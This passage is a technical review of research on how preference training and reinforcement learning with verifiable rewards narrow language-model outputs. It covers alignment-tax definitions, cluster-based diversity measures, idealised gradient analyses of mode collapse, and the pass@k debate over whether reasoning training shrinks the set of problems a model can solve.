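The sharpening of majorities favours the answer most raters chose, which could be unusual, whereas typicality bias favours answers that were already likely under the base model. If raters consistently prefer the familiar answer, the two effects push in the same direction. The surviving answer need not match the majority view of any wider population in either case, because the raters may not represent one.

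### The changing meaning of the alignment tax

Alignment is training a model to behave as people want, and an alignment tax is what the model loses in the process. The phrase first referred mainly to lost ability. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) asked whether making a model helpful, honest and harmless would make it worse at other tasks. They found that simple measures such as a suitable prompt did not reduce the performance of large models.

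*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports an alignment tax in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. People preferred its answers to those of the much larger GPT-3, but RLHF lowered its scores on some public tests of question answering and translation. The team greatly reduced these losses by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

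Kirk and colleagues (2024) described a different drawback of RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike those in their training data, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. A test that accepts one right answer per question doesn't measure this loss, so a model could improve on every such test while its answers became more alike.

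*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, cites their finding to support the claim that alignment objectives overemphasise a narrow set of answers.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, uses the phrase for both the loss of variety in a model's answers and the resulting failure of some tools that detect likely errors. These tools sample several answers and check whether they differ, so they don't flag a wrong answer that the model gives ten times out of ten. Liu credits Lin and colleagues (2024) with coining the term in its older sense, although Askell and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues had already used it.

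### How often all the answers fall into one group

Liu's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who ran the experiments on one Apple computer with compressed versions of the models. The main comparison uses the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, with ten sampled answers to each. Software sorts the answers into clusters, and the single-cluster rate is the share of questions whose ten answers all fall in one cluster.

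| Model | Average clusters in 10 answers | Single-cluster rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 14B, instruct | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 7.27 | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 7.87 | 1.0% |
| Zephyr 7B chain: base | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Zephyr 7B chain: after SFT | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Zephyr 7B chain: after DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B chain: base | 9.46 | 0.0% |
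| Tülu 3 8B chain: after SFT | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B chain: after DPO and RLVR | 9.31 | 0.5% |

The instruct version of Qwen3 gave far less varied answers than its base version. The differences between families are almost as large. Tülu 3 finished with nearly as many clusters as its base model, and its answers formed a single cluster on only one of the 200 questions. Its answers also became more varied again after SFT. Post-training with human preferences can therefore leave the number of clusters almost unchanged, though the families differ in size and training data as well as in their preference training.

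Liu uses the Zephyr models to argue that DPO drives the collapse and SFT doesn't. The table supports this only weakly. Single-cluster questions rose from three to eight out of 200 at DPO, but the average number of clusters fell about as much at SFT (0.65) as at DPO (0.62). The Olmo 3 results don't single out one stage either, since the model's two main branches lost diversity at different points.

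The clusters Liu calls semantic are a poor guide to meaning because the main method compares spelling. It groups two answers if they share enough two-letter sequences, or if a chain of similar answers connects them. When Liu sorted the Qwen3 answers with NLI classifiers instead, the single-cluster rate was 6% to 9%, compared with 28.5% by spelling. Embeddings raised the rate. On all 790 questions in Liu's version of the test, it was 40% by spelling and 79% by embedding.

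The good result for Tülu 3 may partly reflect this choice of measure. Stories from Olmo 3, a model from the same institute, became more varied in wording but more alike in content, and a method that compares spelling would miss that change in content. Liu's table doesn't show whether the ten answers from Tülu 3 made different claims.

Answer length also changes the rates. The main comparison cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, the rate for Qwen3 fell from 32% at 40 tokens to 10% at 100 and 8% at 200, partly because longer texts are less likely to match exactly. Liu's abstract instead gives 33.5% at 200 tokens on 200 questions.

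Liu's results also conflict with the method as described. Requiring more similarity before two answers join should produce more clusters and fewer single-cluster questions, but Liu reports that the share of single-cluster questions rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold increases from 0.3 to 0.5. Either the description or the numbers must be wrong. The gap between the two Qwen3 models is large enough that some real narrowing is likely, but the exact rates need an independent check.

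Liu also measured the entropy of the Zephyr models' next-token predictions. After DPO, it was still 66% of the base model's, although whole answers had become more alike. This supports the objection, raised against one early test of mode collapse, that next-token probabilities can stay spread out while the finished answers converge.

### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) conclude that quality control and longer answers largely explain the apparent loss of diversity after alignment. Alignment suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful text, and it combines information from several base-model answers into one. They found little evidence that it suppresses useful information.

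If someone asks why walking is good for the heart, a base model might mention blood pressure in one answer, weight in another and stress in a third, with a few off-topic replies. An aligned model might list all three reasons every time. Its answers would be nearly identical, so its diversity score would be much lower, but a person who asks once would learn more than from one base model answer. The growth in distinct claims that Wright and colleagues found between GPT-4o and GPT-5 would also fit this pattern, since their measure counts the claims in the answers rather than how much the answers differ.

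*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures effective semantic diversity, the variety among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-trained models used less varied words and sentence or program structures than base and SFT models, but they scored higher on effective semantic diversity. They did so because they produced more outputs that met the threshold, not because those outputs were more varied.

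Like distinct@K, a score of this kind can rise while good answers become more alike. For example, a base model might write programs that work 20% of the time, with any two working programs differing in 90% of cases. After preference training, 80% of its programs might work, but any two working programs might differ in only 50% of cases. The chance that two samples both work and differ would then rise from 3.6% to 32%. Someone with a fixed number of attempts would be better off with the trained model, even though its working programs are less varied.

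Olmo 3's correct solutions to short Python problems also became more alike, so the lost variety did not come only from poor answers. However, most of the loss among correct solutions occurred during SFT, so it is weak evidence about what preference rewards do by themselves.

The argument about longer answers holds best when one answer can list several possibilities, such as the benefits of walking, the causes of a war, or the positions on a contested question. Length doesn't help when each answer has room for only one option. A short story has one plot, and if a model nearly always names the doctor Amelia, making the story longer won't introduce other names.

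## Rewards for correct answers

A reward model can score one good answer slightly above another, and preference training then magnifies the difference. RLVR gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0, so there is no difference between correct answers to magnify. Models trained this way still tend to settle on a few of the correct answers. The reward doesn't favour this outcome, so the cause is probably how training reaches a high reward.

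### One training step

At each step, the software takes a problem, samples a group of answers from the current model and checks each one. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, and a group of ten samples contains A three times, B twice and a wrong answer five times. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct sample has an advantage of 0.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns these into 1 and −1, but the variant Dr. GRPO skips that division.) A and B have the same advantage, but three samples push the model towards A and only two push it towards B. If all ten samples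 are correct, or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Infinitely many optimal policies

Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a right-or-wrong reward leaves infinitely many policies (distributions over answers) optimal. If A and B are both correct, a model that always answers A, one that splits evenly between A and B, and one that answers B 99% of the time and A 1% all earn the maximum average reward of 1.

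A KL penalty determines how the optimal model divides probability among equally rewarded answers, by keeping the base model's proportions. Dymetman proves that as the penalty's weight β shrinks towards zero, the optimal model approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

He also offers a reason why real training might miss this target. The difference in the objective between two policies is

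(difference in accuracy) − β × (difference in KL divergence from the base model)

As β shrinks, even a small advantage in accuracy outweighs a large departure from the base model. If a model can't represent the filtered distribution exactly, a narrow policy with few errors can score higher than a broad one with slightly more. One of his examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. He compares a policy that is 93% accurate and close to the filtered model with one that is 98% accurate but gives the same answer 88% of the time. With his figures, the narrow policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

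In another example, the answers are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is correct if its first and last digits match. The trained model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it can't reliably return to the first digit after a different middle one, but it can learn to repeat a digit. At β = 0.2, 97% of its answers were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000. The filtered model would give the other six correct strings about 49% of the time.

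Broader coverage would have meant much lower accuracy here, since the restricted model that best covers the filtered distribution, measured by forward KL, is right only 39% of the time. Language models can condition on all of the preceding text, so it is unclear how much such a limit affects them. But Dymetman also found collapse at small β in a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. In that case, the narrowing must come from the path training takes.

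### How a small lead grows

An idealised model with three possible answers, A, B and one wrong answer, shows how this can happen. Each answer has its own adjustable score z, and its probability is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all three. The average reward is the total accuracy, P = pA + pB. Plain policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on P:

rate of change of z_A = pA(1 − P)

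rate of change of z_B = pB(1 − P)

rate of change of z_wrong = −P(1 − P)

The log-odds of A over B, ln(pA/pB), equal z_A − z_B. They therefore grow at the rate

(pA − pB)(1 − P)

With pA = 0.3 and pB = 0.2, the score of A rises at 0.15 and that of B at 0.10, so the log-odds of A over B grow at 0.05. The group of ten gives the same figures. For A, three pushes of 0.5 averaged over ten samples make 0.15. After one update with a step size of 1, A has a probability of 36%, B 23% and the wrong answer 41%. A is now 1.58 times as likely as B, up from 1.5, so it starts the next update with a larger lead.

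In the limit of very small steps, the equations have an exact solution. The table shows how this solution evolves from the same starting point. The last column is the effective number of modes among correct answers.

| Accuracy | A | B | A's share of correct answers | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% | 1.92 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 69% | 1.74 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 83% | 1.40 |
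| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 93% | 1.16 |

B becomes more common at first, because training removes wrong answers faster than A's lead over B grows. Most of the narrowing comes after accuracy passes 90%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also attributes diversity loss to updates on problems the model can already solve, though it measures that loss by pass@k. Under plain policy gradient, reaching 99% accuracy takes nearly eight times as long as reaching 90%, so a run that stops early would keep much of B.

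The idealisation simplifies training by using exact averages instead of random groups, omitting the KL penalty, and letting the three scores move independently. In a real model, all answers depend on the same weights, so training on A or on other problems can also make B more or less likely. d'Aliberti and colleagues analyse the same kind of idealised model with any number of correct answers and find that the one that starts out most likely eventually gets all the probability. They also prove that Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a method that gives successes more weight when they are rare, move the model in the same average direction at different speeds. The table therefore holds for both methods, though the time needed differs.

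Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach a similar formula for GRPO. They put the expected change in the log-odds at each update at

η × K × A⁺ × (pA − pB)

Here η is the learning rate, K is the group size and A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer. The formula depends on A's lead in the same way. The factor 1 − P is contained in A⁺, because a correct answer's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is 1 minus the group's accuracy. Lochab and colleagues say the drift grows with the gap between the two probabilities, which is true only if A⁺ stays the same. In the table, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.35 as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, but the drift under plain policy gradient falls from 0.050 to 0.035.

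The analysis also accounts for chance. If A and B start out equally likely, the idealised rate is zero and neither should gain on the other. But a random group often contains more of one than the other, and the update then favours that one. In simulations that started with equal probabilities, GRPO collapsed onto whichever correct answer got ahead by chance. Random sampling also puts rare answers at a disadvantage. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16. In the other groups, the update doesn't reinforce it, and it tends to lose probability to the answers that do appear.

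### Before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues looked for this narrowing on ModeBench. The table describes the benchmark's five domains, with the average number of known modes per problem at the easiest level.

| Domain | Task | What counts as one mode | Known modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour points so that no linked pair matches | The full set of colours | 6 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 5 |
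| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each input | The list of outputs | 229 |
| MathIR | Choose algebraic operations that isolate x | The sequence of equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each domain with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which gives 15 comparisons before and after training. Each run made eight passes over 384 problems with 16 samples per problem, and the team tested the model on 128 other problems. Diversity among correct answers, measured by PCMD, fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22, although this count depends on accuracy as well as diversity.

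More sampling during training did not prevent the collapse. With the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average PCMD after Dr. GRPO was 0.004 with groups of 16 and 0.008 with groups of 24. After twelve training passes instead of eight, it was 0.013. A KL penalty preserved more variety but lowered average accuracy across the three domains where the team could measure it.

These experiments are good evidence that RLVR itself narrows a model's outputs, because they compare the same model before and after RLVR. They are weaker evidence about training for reasoning, because models give only final answers in ModeBench and so didn't learn to write out a chain of thought, and because most runs used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

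### Concentration in frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and open frontier models, with eight samples per problem at three levels of difficulty. The effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without the algebra problems, the highest value was 1.58. The team averaged PCMD over problems before converting it, which can hide differences between problems. If half the problems had one effective mode and half had 2.8, this method would give about 1.5.

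OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was especially repetitive at graph colouring. It answered each of the 128 third-level problems eight times, and all 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time, whereas they would have matched about 19% of the time if the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings.

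Eight samples could miss rarer solutions, so the team drew 512 from the same model on 32 problems per domain and level. The average number of different colourings rose only to between 1.7 and 2.6, depending on the level. Doubling the samples from 256 to 512 added at most 0.27 to that average. The model may still be able to produce the missing colourings, but one that doesn't appear in 512 draws probably has less than a 0.6% chance of appearing in any single draw.

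For Python, the model found between 1.3 and 3.8 modes in 512 draws, out of an average of 222 to 355. This gap is the largest but probably the least important, because a function that always returns the smallest divisor above 1 is correct and simple, and few users would want hundreds of other lists of divisors. PantryPlan is closer to a real request, and there the model found 5 to 7 of about 16 sets of ingredients.

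Prompt wording accounts for part of the concentration. The harder algebra prompts include guidance on the order of operations. When the team replaced this guidance with neutral wording, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers.

Turning off the written reasoning had mixed effects. PCMD fell from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3. For some models, reasoning before the answer may itself narrow the choice, unlike in most of the Olmo 3 tests.

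These results show how concentrated the finished models are, but not why. The study includes no base versions or intermediate checkpoints for comparison, and the models' developers may have combined RLVR with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Any of those stages could have removed the missing solutions.

### Where in an answer the narrowing happens

A model could stop giving a solution either because it no longer starts it or because it starts it and then makes a mistake. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguish these two causes using Countdown problems, this time with written reasoning. A solver lists all valid solutions and groups them by entrance, the first number and operator. For example, 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and both use the entrance "4 ×".

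One study trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and measured coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 samples. Coverage rose from 10% in the base model to 34% at step 50, as the model learned the answer format, and then fell to 11% by step 275. Between those two steps, single-sample accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, which is described in the text as a fiftyfold increase but is less than sixfold by the figures in the study's table. Coverage also halved on the 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps, so the loss doesn't come only from problems it had stopped solving. A public series of GRPO checkpoints followed the same pattern.

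To find which tokens became less likely during training, Zhou and Li computed the log-probability of the same valid solutions under an early and a late checkpoint. Up to the first operator, the log-probability per token fell by 4.50, so each token became about 90 times less likely on average. After the first operator, it fell by only 0.28. The largest drop was on the first number.

They then supplied the entrance and let the late checkpoint continue. The share of attempts that ended in a valid solution with the chosen entrance rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Part of this increase is automatic, because an answer that already begins with "4 ×" can hardly fall into another group. The early checkpoint is a better comparison, and it completed only 11.3% of attempts from the same kind of start. Training had therefore made the model better at finishing these solutions, even though it began them less often.

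The result was similar for 28 entrances that the model had used at step 50 but not in any of 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the step-275 checkpoint reached a valid solution 53% of the time and the step-50 checkpoint 48%, a difference within the margin of error. The model could still use these approaches even though it no longer generated them on its own.

Restoring part of an earlier checkpoint might bring back some of the lost solutions. Zhou and Li blended the weights of layers 20 to 28 with their values from step 50 and left the other layers unchanged. On 100 test problems with 64 samples each, coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. Single-sample accuracy rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, which could be chance. They attribute the gain in coverage to reopened entrances, but most of the valid solutions were still missing, and they tested only one training run.

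School and competition mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so for larger models Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each answer. After RLVR, this entropy was 30% lower than in the base model at 7 billion parameters and 41% lower at 14 billion. In one word problem, the solver has to work out how many cookies Henry baked last year. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, the model did this in none of the 64 answers and set up the same kind of equation in 53.

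RLVR did not have this effect on every model. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the entropy of the first calculation was 1.19 after SFT, 1.27 after DPO and 1.14 after RLVR, while accuracy rose from 45% to 61%. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that RLVR barely changed the diversity of Olmo 3 Think's final answers. This may be because SFT had already given the model a reasoning style that needed less change during RLVR, but the comparison doesn't test this.

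Zhou and Li also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the solver's own solutions. Coverage was 47% with one example solution per problem and 77% with eight. They conclude that the narrowing comes from reinforcement learning and not from mathematical reasoning in general. However, the comparison favours SFT because its training data included alternative solutions that an RLVR model would have had to find by itself.

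### Fixed patterns of reasoning

Output diversity falls more on problems the model was trained on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for 200 steps and sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems. The solutions became steadily less diverse in wording, meaning and logical agreement.

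When the team grouped the solutions by shared algebraic phrases, most training problems had two to four groups, so the solutions didn't converge on a single method. About 45% of training problems had at most two groups, compared with 22% of problems the model had not seen. Recurring phrases became more common on both kinds of problem, so some of the narrowing carries over to new problems.

The difference can help detect training data, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues used the similarity between a model's solutions to guess which problems had been in its training set. Given one training problem and one unseen problem, their method identified the training problem about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. For the publicly released models, many of the unseen problems came from difficult competitions, so some of the difference in variety may be due to the difficulty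 of the problems rather than to training on them.

A model's reasoning can also become less useful without becoming less varied. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, studied agents, models that act over several turns, for example to browse the web. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of an agent's reasoning could stay stable while the agent began using fixed templates that hardly depended on the task. The paper calls this template collapse.

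Entropy doesn't reveal the problem because it is measured one prompt at a time. Suppose an agent has four stock openings and picks one at random whatever the prompt. Its entropy is 2 bits for every prompt, the same as for an agent that picks from a separate set of four openings suited to each prompt. Mutual information distinguishes the two agents. It is the entropy of the reasoning over all prompts together minus the average entropy for a single prompt. With two equally common prompts, it is 2 − 2 = 0 bits for the first agent and 3 − 2 = 1 bit for the second, which is enough to tell which prompt the reasoning came from.

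In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mutual information tracked final performance much more closely than entropy did. They attribute template collapse to groups in which all the samples earn similar rewards. The advantages are then close to zero, so the other terms in the training objective have more influence and reduce the differences between responses to different prompts. A bonus for high entropy would do little to fix this, because it rewards variation among responses to the same prompt, which these agents already have.

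## Whether reasoning training reduces what a model can solve

A model that drops one solution to a problem may still solve it another way. Becoming unable to solve some problems at all would be a more serious loss. RLVR clearly raises the chance that a single answer is correct, but researchers disagree about what happens to pass@k when k reaches the hundreds or thousands, and about whether a lower pass@k at that scale means that the model has lost an ability.

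### Base models overtake at large k

The dispute began when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The comparison used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME, an American competition. The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern, although most of those comparisons started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

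The curves can cross because training makes some problems easy and others almost impossible. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 30% to 45%, but average pass@8 falls from 94% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from a competition-level set. The table gives the percentage solved.

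| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 training steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. The base model's advantage at large k is common but not universal. Of six RLVR algorithms, three finished marginally above the base model at pass@256 on the new problems, and all six did on MATH-500, an easier set.

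Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that RLVR adds no new reasoning. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems and the RLVR model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a test on only two problems, the base model also gave a high probability to solutions that the RLVR model had written. On a published list of about 50 programming problems, the RLVR model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not. These results are better evidence for a net loss in solvable problems than for the claim that RLVR adds nothing new.

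### Losses during fine-tuning

Pass@k can begin to decline before reinforcement learning. According to Yue and colleagues, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k on GSM8K fell quickly in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and that reinforcement learning did not restore it. Dang and colleagues attributed the drop to a loss of diversity, which can lower pass@k even while pass@1 improves. Reinforcement learning may not restore diversity because it can reinforce only solutions the model still samples.

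*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) measured the narrowing by sampling 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from Gemma 2 2B at different points during SFT. With longer training, the solutions contained fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic, and they became more alike in meaning. Each problem has one correct answer, so fewer distinct answers could just reflect fewer errors. The drop in distinct arithmetic sequences is better evidence that the model lost methods, but that count also includes wrong solutions.

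*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent collapse in RL-trained models, whose pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. This is compatible with the results at large k. In a GRPO run reported in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the trained model fell behind its base model between k = 4 and k = 8 on MATH-500, but only around k = 16 on AIME 2025. A test that stopped at 10 attempts would therefore miss the crossover on AIME 2025.

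SFT can also widen the range of problems a model solves. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT and another by DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. With one attempt on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% of problems and the SFT model 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the DAPO model 55%. SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks. Yue and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k. SFT's effect therefore seems to depend on whether the examples contain methods that the student lacked.

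### Counting questions gained and lost

Pass@k shows only the net change in the number of questions a model solves. One model that Wu and colleagues tested solved 12 questions in a language benchmark before RLVR and 12 after, but it had lost two of the original 12 and gained two others. They therefore compare models question by question, using the set of questions for which at least one of n sampled answers passes the check, which they call empirical support.

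The table shows the counts for six models, with 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 to each of the other questions. The starting models had already learned to reason through fine-tuning, so they are not base models. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Share of earlier successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
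| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.9% |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but each kept at least 93% of its earlier successes. Some changes are sampling noise, because a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may go unsolved on a second test. Such noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could explain Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains, but not ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains.

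The model may still be able to solve a lost question. After 8,192 failures in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence.

Reasoning training can also make some correct facts harder to get from a model. Wu and colleagues tested 433 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, using GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. The first version of ProRL gained 3 questions and lost 26, so the share it answered correctly at least once fell from 23.3% to 18.0%. AceReason-Nemotron 7B gained 10 and lost 23, and Skywork gained 13 and lost 20. The two larger models together gained 4 and lost 7.

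This doesn't show that the model has forgotten those facts. If a question asks for a year, a model that knows nothing about the event may still name the right one somewhere in 2,048 attempts. A model that guesses less widely would then miss the question without having lost any knowledge. The judge's mistakes can also make a question look solved. If the judge wrongly accepted one incorrect answer in 1,000, independently each time, it would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 2,048 incorrect answers.

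### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Guessing can also inflate scores in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought.

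Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the DAPO model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct as well as the answer, the DAPO model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could mostly solve within a few attempts, and no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too different from the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

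They also offer a reason why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for flawed ones. The average reward is then 0.41, so sound solutions score 0.49 above average and flawed ones 0.21 below. As a result, training on average makes sound reasoning more common. This doesn't establish how many different sound methods remain, and a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer is still rewarded. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually solved most of the easier training problems almost every time, but many of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning.

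A smaller language model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. The AIME result held whether one, most or all of these verdicts had to be favourable. Accepting flawed solutions would help whichever model writes more of them, probably the base model, so such errors are unlikely to have created the gap. But the judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, which would count against the base model if it skips steps.

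Yue and colleagues hand-checked solutions to problems that a model had answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and their results suggest that guessing explains less. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems and one ambiguous case, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. These samples are tiny and come from smaller models than those in Wen and colleagues' test, so they don't resolve the conflict between the two results on AIME.

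Programming problems are a better test than mathematics because a wrong program rarely passes every unit test by luck. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reported that the model kept a lead over its starting model on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. But Wu and colleagues found that, with 2,048 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter version solved 83 of the 131 problems and its starting model solved 84. Yue and colleagues also found that starting models overtook their trained versions on code as the number of attempts grew. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate what starting models can solve in mathematics, but they can't account for all the results.

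### Longer training on more kinds of task

*ProRL* (2025) argues that RLVR can expand what a model solves if training lasts long enough and covers enough subjects. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model could explore. The team reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged declines in pass@k. Its method adds a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model.

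The best evidence for expansion comes from a separate study by Wu and colleagues, which used puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym. Four of its researchers had also worked on ProRL. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the starting model and ProRL solved.

| Puzzle type | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Start, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
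| Colouring a graph of 20 points | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Transforming a row of digits | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| Counting legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |

On graph colouring, the starting model was close to catching up with ProRL. ProRL's lead on boxnet was larger and persisted after more than 16,000 attempts. On leg counting, ProRL led at first and then fell behind. Some gains in such tests can also reflect formatting, since ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and the starting model often wrote its answers in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more formats to reduce this problem.

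The totals of questions gained and lost don't include these puzzles, so ProRL and its critics disagree partly because they count different tasks. On the benchmarks the totals cover, version 2 gained 12 more questions than version 1 but also lost 12 more. Of version 2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. This somewhat supports the idea that RLVR expands coverage most where the starting model had little practice, but not the idea that it expands coverage in general.

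### Training after a problem is already solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes the loss to further training on problems the model can already solve. During training, a model typically answers each problem eight times. If one answer is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise its pass@256.

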